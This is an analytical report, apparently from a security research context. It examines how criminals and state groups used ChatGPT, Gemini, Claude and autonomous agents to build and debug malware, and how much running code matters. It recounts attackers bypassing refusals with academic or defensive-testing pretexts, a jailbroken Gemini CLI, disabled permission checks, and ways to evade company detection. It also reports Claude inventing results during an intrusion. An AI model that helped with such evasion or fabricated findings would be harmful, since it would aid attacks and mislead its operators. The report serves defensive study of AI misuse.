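The second case, in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025), involves a Russian-language operator who used a small number of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups because it saw the users posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups. The operator was working on programs to control other people's computers remotely, steal their login details and avoid detection.

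ChatGPT refused clearly malicious requests. The operator mostly obtained components that are harmless on their own, and OpenAI thinks the operator probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. Some requests required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, while others were routine, such as generating passwords in bulk. The operator returned to the same code across several conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing.

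OpenAI says its models executed none of the operator's tools, so for this work the operator was in the same position as someone whose chat model cannot run code. Development still continued, though it is less clear whether it succeeded. OpenAI describes some of the code as working, but it could not verify anything that happened off its platform and presumably based that description on the conversations.

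OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had given the operator any capability they could not have got from public sources. The models could still have provided uplift by saving time. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Phishing and scripting support* (2025), about a group whose work appeared to serve Chinese intelligence, also reports no new offensive capability. It lists shorter cycles of revision and "quicker adjustments when something failed" among the advantages the group sought, and a manual relay provides both.

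The findings apply to the models of 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 reports that Google found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that it believes they developed the exploit with AI. Google does not think they used Gemini, and it has not established whether a person or an agent tested the code.

### A script that contained its server's address

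TEMP.Zagros, also known as MuddyWater, is a hacking group sponsored by the Iranian state. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the group was moving from publicly available tools to its own malware, and used Gemini for research. When Gemini declined to help, the group gave innocent-sounding academic reasons for its questions.

In one conversation, the group asked for help with a script that decrypted incoming requests and ran the commands in them, which let the operators transfer files and control a computer remotely. The script contained the encryption key and the domain name of the group's command server.

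Defenders can use the domain name to block connections to the server and search their records for computers that have already contacted it. They may also be able to use the key to read messages they have captured. Google says the disclosure helped it disrupt the wider campaign and gave it a direct view of the group's infrastructure and abilities, but it does not say how much of the disruption depended on the script.

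The group could probably have replaced both details with placeholders and received the same help. But copying a whole file is quicker than checking it for secrets, and a person who doesn't know where the fault is can't easily tell which parts the model needs. An attacker who describes errors in general terms reveals less, but experiments by Dai and colleagues suggest that the model's repairs then succeed somewhat less often.

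OpenAI reported a similar slip by users it linked to North Korea. While debugging code for Apple computers, they revealed the web addresses where they kept several program files. Security companies did not appear to know about the files at the time, and OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service.

### What the company learns and what it misses

Pasted material can identify people and campaigns even when it contains no server address. A traceback often includes a file's full path, which may contain the name of the user or project. In the China-linked case, details of the group's code matched published descriptions of a known malware family. OpenAI also got an idea of the developers' skill from the code, because they discussed the finer points of encryption and then used a single fixed key.

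Network results that users paste into a chat can reveal their targets. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) describes users linked to Chinese hacking groups who pasted in text for the model to extract network addresses and computer names. OpenAI says the investigation gave it "unusually broad visibility" into how these groups worked.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Korean-language malware support* (2025) describes many accounts that sent messages in the same narrow periods, which fitted East Asian time zones. Each account seemed to serve one purpose, much as in ScopeCreep. OpenAI noted similarities to North Korean operations but did not attribute the activity to anyone.

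The company can't see what happens when the code runs. It knows only what users report, and they have more reason to report a failure than a success. If the messages stop after a repair, the program may have worked, or the developer may have given up or switched to another model. OpenAI faced similar uncertainty in the Korean-language case. The accounts overlapped with a known campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in it.

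Companies can use other sources to learn some of what the chats don't show. OpenAI used the code repository and VirusTotal, not the chats, to learn how far ScopeCreep had spread. Google also investigates break-ins and tracks hacking groups, so it can sometimes match a conversation with later events. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 describes an unidentified attacker who used Gemini to look for specific people's email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all those accounts.

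### Debugging in the 2026 reports

Attackers kept using chat models to fix code in 2026. The February tracker describes a Chinese group, UNC795, that consulted Gemini several days a week, partly to troubleshoot its code. Gemini refused to create capabilities that broke Google's rules. Another Chinese group, APT41, used it to troubleshoot in real time, and the Iranian group APT42 used it to debug malware and other attack tools. Google says it disrupted these campaigns by exploiting the groups' security failures, as it had with TEMP.Zagros, but does not describe the failures.

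In May, Google reported that attackers, like ordinary users, most often used language models for research and troubleshooting. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) also lists writing and debugging malware among attackers' uses of AI.

Malware developers also spread their work over several companies' models. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) summarises Google's findings on a China-linked espionage group that could send its requests, including errors to debug, to Claude, Gemini or Codex. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each company then sees only part of the work, as if the ScopeCreep developer had opened every new account with a different provider. The parts are harder to connect because no single company has them all, although companies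 can share what they find.

The larger change in 2026 is that attackers handed more of the work to agents. AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), although some users still treated Claude as a conversational engineering assistant. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that attackers are also using or testing frameworks in which agents scan targets and adjust their tactics to the results.

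### Whether the relay helps defenders

Whether defenders benefit when attackers have to paste their errors into a chat, as OpenAI's judgement on ScopeCreep could suggest, depends on what the attackers would otherwise do. A developer who uses ChatGPT gives OpenAI a chance to notice that it wouldn't have if the developer worked alone or asked for help on a private forum. But a company deciding whether to run code is choosing between having users paste errors and offering an agent loop, and an agent's traffic passes through the company too.

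| Arrangement | What the AI company receives | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Manual relay | Requests, code and the results the user decides to paste | Unreported runs and anything the user removed |
| Agent loop on the user's computer | Requests, code and the results the scaffold returns | Use of the finished program outside the loop |
| Hosted execution | Requests, code, results and the run itself | Use of the program outside the sandbox |
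| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Nothing | Everything |

An agent loop usually gives the company more evidence than a relay. The scaffold returns output automatically, perhaps hundreds of times, and the attacker can't remove a server address first without building a filter. People who use agents can be careless too. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who ran a large automated search for passwords and keys and exposed a server address, several access tokens and proxy login details. Anthropic does not say how much of this it learned from the model's traffic.

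The relay helps defenders because it is slower. If a company takes an hour to act on an alert, an agent at the average pace estimated earlier completes about 127 steps before the ban, and a person about 49. This matters less when software blocks a harmful request immediately, as Anthropic says its most capable models now do.

A rough formula shows how the chance of detection grows with use. If each result sent to the company leads to detection with probability d, independently of the others, the chance of detection after N results is:

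1 − (1 − d)^N

If d is 1%, the chance of detection is 33% after 40 results and 95% after 300. If d is 0.1%, those chances fall to 4% and 26%. The formula doesn't include who carried the results, but a person carrying them can lower d by removing revealing details and lower N by asking for scripts that do several things at once. The formula also assumes that results are independent, which overstates the company's chance of detection because a detector that overlooks one harmless-looking fragment will probably overlook similar ones.

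Each alert is less useful when attackers switch accounts. In May 2026, Google described services that register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and give attackers anonymous access to the best models. Attackers who use these services don't have to open each account by hand, as the ScopeCreep developer presumably did. Banning one account then does little to stop them unless the company can identify the others.

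Attackers can avoid the company altogether by using an open-weight model. Some users in the Vixen and Keyhole Panda case asked ChatGPT how to set up models such as DeepSeek on their own machines. A Russian group's malware, PROMPTSTEAL, got its commands from an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face. Another user in the Vixen and Keyhole Panda case was using ChatGPT to learn how to replace the manual relay with an agent loop, which would automatically send a model the output of each command so that it could write the next one.

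What a company can observe therefore depends more on who hosts the model than on who runs the code. Refusing to run code gives the company no additional evidence. In all three 2025 cases, the evidence came from the conversations, and the company would have received the same requests and code if it had offered execution.

### Attackers who do not appear in the reports

Published cases include only people whom a company detected, which makes pasting errors into a chat model look riskier for attackers than it may be. If 1,000 malware developers did this and the company published its ten most interesting cases, those ten would look much the same whether it had caught 900 of the developers or 50.

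The bias most affects the claim that using a model exposes an operation early. A developer who removes identifying details, finishes the program and releases it without attracting attention is unlikely to become a case study. If investigators find the malware later, they may never connect it with a chat. TEMP.Zagros appears in Google's report partly because it was careless with a domain name and a key. More careful groups may have asked for the same kind of help.

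ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, in its title. He added that the actors' operations had benefited from it. If he is even roughly right, the published cases are a tiny share of the total.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". An autonomous attack is more notable than a person asking why a connection failed, so the reports probably understate how common ordinary debugging is. Companies also look good when they report that they caught misuse early and that their models gave attackers no new capabilities. The reports include less flattering findings too, such as OpenAI's view that ScopeCreep was probably already in use.

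Larger datasets have the same problem. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80% had misused Claude Code. But they selected accounts with enough detail to classify the user's techniques, and an agent session leaves far more detail than a short chat. The 80% may therefore overstate the share of attackers who use agents.

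Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Users who had only the chat product scored about the same as those who used agents or the API, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that a lack of code execution makes chat users harmless, because the score combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, and does not measure whether an attack worked. Chat users who revealed little would also have been less likely to enter the sample.

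About two-thirds of the accounts in the dataset (560) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a network. Malware development, the most common kind of misuse, suits the manual relay fairly well because handoffs add little work to a program that someone writes once and uses many times. Slow handoffs would hinder movement inside a network the most. Anthropic considered the 54 accounts that did this more dangerous, giving them an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

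Evidence from outside the AI companies avoids part of the selection effect. *Inside Lazarus*, by the security company Expel, describes a North Korean group that used ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor heavily. Over three months, the group obtained data from cryptocurrency wallets worth up to $12 million, although some owners may have had additional protection. The group's use of commercial AI products evidently did not expose it soon enough to prevent the thefts.

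Outside discoveries could also help estimate how many developers the companies miss. If security firms collected 50 malware programs whose authors had clearly used ChatGPT, and OpenAI found that it had already banned ten of those authors, its detection rate for that group would be about 20%. The estimate would leave out malware that OpenAI had stopped before release, so the true rate could be higher. It would also depend on recognising AI-written code, which gets harder if developers remove the signs. Google attributed the criminals' exploit to AI partly because the script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which its authors could easily have deleted.

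## Teenage attackers in Japan and trials with novices

Most of the malware developers in the AI companies' reports seem to have known how to program before they used a chat model. If pasting error messages back to the model works only for people who can program, withholding code execution could at least stop beginners. But two recent cases in Japan seem to suggest that beginners already succeed, since the suspects were teenagers and police say they used ChatGPT.

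### A program passed round a group chat

Kaikatsu Club is a chain of internet cafés. Tokyo police allege that from 18 to 20 January 2025 a group of teenagers sent fraudulent commands to the server behind the chain's app and took more than 7.24 million member records, including names and addresses. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports the first arrest in the case. The suspect, a high school student from Osaka, allegedly used ChatGPT to create the program used in the attack. He admitted the charges and told investigators that it was fun to find vulnerabilities.

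In July 2026 police arrested a second suspect, aged 18. Asia Today, citing two Japanese newspapers, reports that police accuse him of accessing the server 183 times to run the program, and suspect him of collecting about three million of the records. He denies part of the allegations and says he does not remember accessing it that many times. Police suspect a 19-year-old of analysing the data, and are looking into the role of a boy who was in the sixth grade at the time. Police have not confirmed any misuse of the records.

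A finished program carried out the attack. Adnkronos' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports more than 7.24 million commands in three days, or about 28 per second around the clock. Pasting each result into a chat by hand, at 45 seconds each, would have taken more than ten years. If the student used a manual relay at all, it was to develop the program.

The program's author also shared it with others, and according to Adnkronos it circulated in a group chat on social media. Only one member of the group therefore had to be able to make the program, since the others needed only enough skill to run it.

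The known backgrounds of the two main suspects don't fit Asia Today's conclusion that AI let minors without programming knowledge make attack tools. The Osaka student began programming in elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity contest. The 18-year-old, also self-taught, started in about the third grade and once finished third in a cybersecurity contest. The sixth-grader may have been a beginner, but police have not established what he did.

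### A faster version of the attacker's own code

Police accuse a 15-year-old of cancelling 46,812 memberships of Bandai Channel, a Japanese anime streaming service, on 4 November 2025 by sending false information to its server. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* gives the time as 5 p.m. to 8:46 p.m., or about 207 cancellations a minute. Relaying that many results by hand, at 45 seconds each, would have taken 585 hours. The suspect has admitted the allegation and says he had no grudge against the company.

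The suspect had taught himself to program from about the fourth grade. Police say he found the flaw by analysing the service's network traffic. In a statement quoted by NDTV, he said he had written the code for the cancellations himself. It ran slowly, so he asked ChatGPT for help and finished it in another programming language.

If that account is accurate, ChatGPT helped make the program faster but did not find the target or the flaw, or write the first version. The added speed could still have mattered a great deal, because the company was trying to stop the attack. It blocked the suspect's access, and he allegedly carried on by changing his internet address about 30 times. A program one-tenth as fast would have needed almost 38 hours to cancel the same number of accounts. The reports do not include the original version's speed, so the actual gain is unknown.

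Antoniuk reports in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* that the company suspended the platform for more than a month, much longer than the attack lasted, while it repaired its systems and refunded customers.

### No record of pasted errors

None of the reports on either case mentions error messages being pasted back to ChatGPT. Police believe the Kaikatsu suspect used it to create and modify the program, and got answers by avoiding direct language about cyberattacks. "Modifying" could mean fixing errors or adding features. Moving a program to another language usually produces a few errors, so the Bandai suspect may well have pasted some of them, but this is a guess.

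Both attacks needed a computer with internet access. The sandbox that OpenAI released in 2023 had no internet access, and Jiji Press reports that the Bandai commands came from the suspect's own computer. Withholding that kind of sandbox would therefore not have prevented either attack.

Police came across the Osaka student while investigating another group of minors, and identified the Bandai suspect from communication records. The published accounts don't credit OpenAI with discovering either of them.

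In another Japanese case, the alleged profit also came from running a program many times. The Japan Times (2025) reports that police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of using a program they had built with AI to take out mobile phone subscriptions in other people's names. Police believe the boys obtained at least 2,500 subscriptions in about six months and sold them for about ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency.

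The other case involves an adult who had never worked in IT. According to *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), by the security company Trend Micro, he used several AI services in 2023 to write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. A court gave him a suspended three-year sentence in October 2024. Trend Micro treats the case as a sign that people without IT expertise can now make malicious programs. But he was charged with creating the program, not with infecting anyone, so the conviction does not show that he could have carried out an attack.

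### Trials of hacking with a chat model

Unlike arrests, trials also record the beginners who tried and failed. Researchers use them to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet.

Meta ran an early cybersecurity trial for CyberSecEval 3, a set of security tests it published in 2024 with its Llama 3 models. It recruited 62 of its own employees, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each person attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced employees did significantly better with the model.

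The result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is so old. Everyone also used the model in the second round, so practice could have raised the second score or tiredness could have lowered it, and the comparison does not isolate the model's effect. With 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) judged that using language models in cyber operations still required moderate technical expertise, but that more automation might lower this barrier. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, in which 157 people below expert level attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Random assignment avoids the order problem in Meta's design.

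Even a trial of that size has limited precision. With 157 people split into two equal groups and each person scored as succeeding or failing, the smallest detectable difference is about 23 percentage points when roughly half succeed, according to the approximation used earlier for penetration tests. Scoring each stage of a challenge separately can reveal smaller effects.

### Chat users and agents in the same contest

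The capture-the-flag contest that Tang and colleagues studied allows a rough comparison of chat with agents. Participants used an assistant that offered several Claude models and could search a library of security documents. They ran the suggested commands themselves. The researchers also tested four autonomous agents on the same puzzles, using three of the same models.

Most participants said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command before running it, but they usually ran it at once and pasted the output back. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands. The median time between a suggestion and the message with its output was 23 seconds, including the time the command took to run. This is the closest figure to a direct timing of a handoff, and it is about half the 45 seconds assumed here. At that pace, 40 handoffs take about 15 minutes.

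The participants could relay results quickly, but their success varied with their experience of using AI for security puzzles. Those with more experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. The experienced users more often broke a problem into steps and included relevant details, while the others often pasted in the whole puzzle and asked the assistant to solve it.

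Some of the weakest players submitted the same puzzle repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, but this worked only 13% of the time. They stayed in the same conversation, so they didn't get the benefit of a fresh attempt.

Inexperienced users also accounted for 91% of the refusals, though there were only 19. One participant asked outright for a target's social security number. By contrast, police believe the Kaikatsu suspect knew how to phrase requests so that ChatGPT would answer. Refusals may therefore stop clumsy users more often than capable ones.

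The gap between 62% and 27% does not measure the effect of prompting alone. Tang and colleagues defined AI expertise as the number of security challenges a person said they had solved with AI, so their measure partly reflects security experience. They also did not assign people to the two groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 527 teams of non-experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. To address this problem, the researchers tried to spread people with different amounts of LLM experience evenly across the study's three groups.

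The agents' results depended heavily on their scaffolds. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best agent scored 4,900 points and Claude Code scored 4,600, but an agent built for an earlier security benchmark scored 900. With the much weaker Haiku 3.5, the best agent scored 1,100. So giving a novice an agent is not always better than giving them a chat window.

One of the puzzle authors also read some of the logs and found that novices got stuck in the same way as the agents, by repeating variations of a wrong approach. When participants pasted in only the puzzle's text, the assistant did at best about as well as the autonomous agents. It did better when participants added their own observations. This evidence comes from a handful of logs, but it suggests copying and pasting was not the novices' main disadvantage.

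A skilled person could get an agent unstuck with very little effort. The developers of the best agent gave it occasional help on the five puzzles it had failed. The agent then solved two of them, which would have put it in first place. On one of those two, it had originally used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine without a display. A person told it to examine the program's code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked.

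Some beginners did well without such knowledge. One participant with no experience in any of the puzzle categories kept asking the assistant to explain things, used the answers in later requests, and solved several puzzles. That participant said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

### When the hands have to do the work

In a laboratory, a person always has to carry out the steps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on the work needed to produce a virus from genetic material.

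Four people (5.2%) in the model group completed the main workflow, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The p-value was 0.759, so a difference at least this large would appear about three times in four if the models had no effect.

The trial rules out a very large benefit but not a moderate one. With so few successes, it had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the models raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22% or more. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A later analysis of the pooled tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so they may have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

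Small gains can multiply over several steps. If a job has three independent steps and a model makes success at each 1.4 times as likely, the whole job becomes about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. That would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 18%, an increase that a trial of this size could miss. Hong and colleagues also estimated an 81–96% probability, depending on the task, that the models helped participants get through more of the intermediate steps.

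Novices did much better with models when all the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is about a 3.4-fold increase. The reported figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with a model and 0.167 without.

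The two trials differed in their tasks, participants and scoring, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of physical work. But a plausible explanation for the difference is that a model can write an answer or a program in full, while it can only describe how to handle cells. A novice has to turn the description into movements, then put what they see into words.

Relaying error messages is much closer to the computer tasks, because both the commands and the results are text. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore poor evidence that giving a novice code is safe. It is better evidence about attacks that involve physical equipment or anything else the model cannot read as text.

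### Setting up and noticing a wrong answer

Most of the novices in the cybersecurity studies were new to hacking but not to computers. About 85% of Tang and colleagues' participants were studying computer science, cybersecurity or information systems and engineering. Meta recruited its own employees. The novice in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) was one of its authors, a computer science student with about six years of experience in operating and engineering computer systems.

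That student used CAI, the agent whose makers claim large speed advantages over experts. The researchers compared the results with those of 29 people who had tried the same Austrian contest puzzles, and concluded that the agent made it easier to get started by providing an overview and structure, and let the student try many strategies quickly. This is a case study of one participant, who helped write the paper, so it can't give a general success rate.

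The study's first phase was for learning and setting up the agent. Someone who can't install Python or open a terminal will struggle with that set-up too. The manual relay can help with its own set-up, because a chat model can explain the installation and respond to any errors, as long as the user can follow the instructions and describe what is on the screen. These studies provide little evidence of how often complete beginners manage this.

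Hosted execution lets a user run ordinary programs by typing a request, with no set-up. Withholding it therefore hinders beginners more than programmers, who already have somewhere to run the code, but it makes little difference to attacks on other computers.

A novice also has to recognise whether the code worked. This is easy in capture-the-flag puzzles, where the contest accepts or rejects the flag, and in some crimes. The Kaikatsu attackers could see member records arriving, and the Bandai suspect could presumably tell whether the server had accepted a cancellation. In such cases, a novice can keep pasting results into the chat until the program works.

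Other failures are harder to see, such as when a program appears to hide from antivirus software but doesn't, or works on the novice's computer but fails on everyone else's. The novice can ask the model to judge the result. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), non-experts became significantly better at detecting intrusions in network data when a language model pointed out and explained the relevant features. But this was defensive work, and the model was given the data, whereas a novice whose program fails silently may not know that there is anything to paste.

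## Attacks in which software ran the model's commands

In March 2025, attackers who misused Claude were still copying and pasting from chats to build malware and phishing messages. By September, one group had software that ran Claude's commands against real networks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describes the change in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

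### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the September operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. CyberScoop's article gives 30 break-ins, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful.

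The operators built a scaffold around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the scaffold divided the attack into small technical tasks, which several Claude sessions carried out with ordinary security tools. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude Code ran on a computer with Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. The model ran on a server elsewhere, but the commands did not need hosted execution, so withholding it would not have stopped the campaign.

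Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, judging by the speed, volume and pattern of the activity. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In its summary of the report, Anthropic estimates that people made four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

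The full report gives times for two parts of an attack.

| Part of the attack | Claude's work | Operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness, breaking in and exploring the network | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting the contents of a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the operator's short times go with the model's short times, and the long times with the long, the operator did about 3–5% of the work by time. Anthropic puts the human share of total effort at 10–20%, which presumably includes other work, such as choosing targets.

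At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic originally wrote "thousands of requests per second" in the summary and corrected it the next day.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

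### What a manual relay could have matched

In a manual relay, people could have made the same four to six decisions and Claude could have chosen the same commands, but a person would have had to run them. Anthropic does not give the number of steps, but at the average pace in *TraceLab*, an agent takes about 127 to 509 steps in one to four hours. A 45-second handoff at each step would add 1.6 to 6.4 hours, so as a rough estimate, one person could finish the first part of an attack in a long working day.

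Thirty targets would be much harder for one person. At the upper estimate, the handoffs for the first part alone would take about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Klein thinks the campaign would have required about ten people without the agent. A state can assign ten people to an operation, so having to relay results would have made this one more expensive but would not have prevented it. A lone criminal would have more trouble finding ten helpers.

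A person relaying commands could not have matched the peak rate of two requests per second if every request needed a handoff. That rate is 7,200 requests an hour, which would take 90 people pasting without a break. The peak may have been short, however, since 5,000 requests at that rate take only 42 minutes. Anthropic also doesn't define a request. If the figure includes traffic that security tools sent to the targets, a person could have started an equally fast scan by pasting one command.

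The group made little use of the agent's ability to work overnight. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and took weekends off.

A human relay might even have handled the invented passwords better, because the person typing the commands would have seen each login fail. The group chose to have software run the commands and people provide guidance, much as in the assisted condition of *AutoPenBench*.

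Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. A relay could have made detection harder by producing less traffic each day, or easier by giving Anthropic more days to notice.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outside researchers criticised the report soon after it appeared. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that defenders can look for on their networks. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

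The Stack collected harsher reactions. A security specialist known as djnn complained that readers could verify very little of the report, which didn't name the tools or explain how to recognise such an attack. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open-source models.

LeCun questions Anthropic's motives but doesn't identify an error in the account. Beaumont is right that the techniques were familiar, and Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. But an attack with familiar tools can still go faster when a model chooses and runs them.

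Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that the report did not establish which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ordinary software could have done anyway, or say how often people had to intervene. These omissions matter more for measuring the gain from an agent loop. The 80–90% figure compares Claude's share of the work with the operators' share, not the agent with a skilled attacker using conventional scripts or with someone relaying Claude's commands by hand.

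Some critics also found the choice of model strange. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said that a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy would probably build its own system, and suggested that this one wanted publicity. Her suggestion is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that other state groups work the same way.

Anthropic addressed part of the criticism in later reports by publishing indicators for several of its September 2026 cases. Researchers outside the AI companies have also obtained logs from attackers' agents, which show in more detail what the software did.

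### What took six minutes

One set of logs belonged to a Russian-speaking criminal who ran a botnet, a group of infected computers controlled remotely through a server. The criminal used Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, which runs on the user's computer and gets its replies from a Gemini model. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, analyses more than 200 sessions from March and April 2026.

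The criminal already had a small botnet of eight computers at a dental clinic. Security products had begun to block its connections, so the criminal wanted to move it to a new control server. The title misleadingly suggests that the criminal broke into something in six minutes, and the subtitle says that the criminal used AI to "build and deploy" a botnet. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) more accurately describes the event as a rebuild.

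The criminal first had the agent summarise the old set-up in a written guide, then told it to study the migration. TrendAI gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:42 | The criminal gives the instruction |
| 12:48 | The new server is running |
| 14:20 | The criminal returns from a break, and the agent reports that no infected computers have connected |
| 15:12 | The agent traces the fault to the old server, which is still receiving traffic, and asks the criminal to shut it down |
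| 15:22 | The criminal shuts it down, and the infected computers reconnect |

The six minutes therefore cover setting up a replacement server from an existing guide. The botnet did not work again until 160 minutes after the instruction. TrendAI says the later debugging took only ten minutes, but 62 minutes passed between the agent's report of the fault and the repair.

TrendAI does not say how many turns the migration took. If it took 20, handoffs of 45 seconds each would have added 15 minutes. The new server would have been ready after 21 minutes instead of six, and the botnet would have worked again after about 175 minutes instead of 160. The criminal's break and the fault with the old server delayed the botnet much more than handoffs would have.

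TrendAI also says that the criminal did "just 11% of the work". This figure is the criminal's share of the text in the logs, which is an imperfect measure of work because a short instruction can matter more than a long reply. TrendAI's more detailed estimates are that the agent did 80% of the architectural design, 90% of the diagnosis and debugging, and all of the coding and running of commands. In a manual relay, the model could have done most of the same design, coding and diagnosis, but the criminal would have had to run every command.

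The guide and two other text files contained everything the agent needed to restore the botnet, and together they fit on four printed pages. TrendAI argues that even a non-technical criminal could use such files. That remains untested, because this criminal was already running a botnet. Because the files are plain text, someone without an agent could also give them to a chat model and carry out the steps by hand.

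The agent refused to build a program that would spread by itself, and the criminal gave up on some other requests after refusals. At other times, Gemini declined a request but suggested how the criminal could get round the obstacle manually. The criminal then had to do those parts of the work by hand, which made them more like a manual relay.

In another intrusion, the agent found a company's internal administration page, but the conversation grew so long that the model lost track of the task and the attempt failed. GPT-4 had the same problem in the 2023 penetration tests, where people ran the commands.

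### Agents that worked without an operator

Other attackers in 2026 let their agents run for longer without intervening. The Record reports that Hermes, an open-source agent, appeared to do much of the work in an intrusion at Thailand's Finance Ministry. The attackers had turned on a setting that lets Hermes run commands without human approval. The security company Hunt.io discovered this because the attackers had left hundreds of files, including the agent's logs, publicly accessible while the intrusion was still under way.

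Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who combined Hermes with the Chinese model DeepSeek. DeepSeek assessed weaknesses, wrote code and chose targets, while Hermes gave it access to a command line. The attacker had also switched off the permission checks that four AI coding tools applied on the attacker's computer. Unit 42 notes that this did not affect controls on the AI companies' servers.

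Google investigated a campaign in which AI agents gathered thousands of login credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker built the system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The system handled errors without an operator. In a manual relay, someone would have had to paste each error into the chat.

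Some attacks on many targets would still have been possible with a person as the relay. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. If each company took 40 turns and each handoff took 45 seconds, the relay would have taken a person 15 of the hours available in those four days.

Another group used agents to collect more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, or roughly one set a minute. If each set had required one handoff, a few people working in shifts could have kept up. The number of handoffs could have been much smaller, because a single command can collect many tokens.

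Pasting results back by hand would have been far less practical in the search for software flaws that Anthropic attributes to a group of Chinese-speaking operators. The group's agents examined the software inside network equipment, wrote code to exploit possible flaws, tested it on copies in the group's laboratory and revised it until it worked. One such process produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The agents made thousands of calls to a tool that translates compiled programs back into readable code, and some of the research continued while the operators were away.

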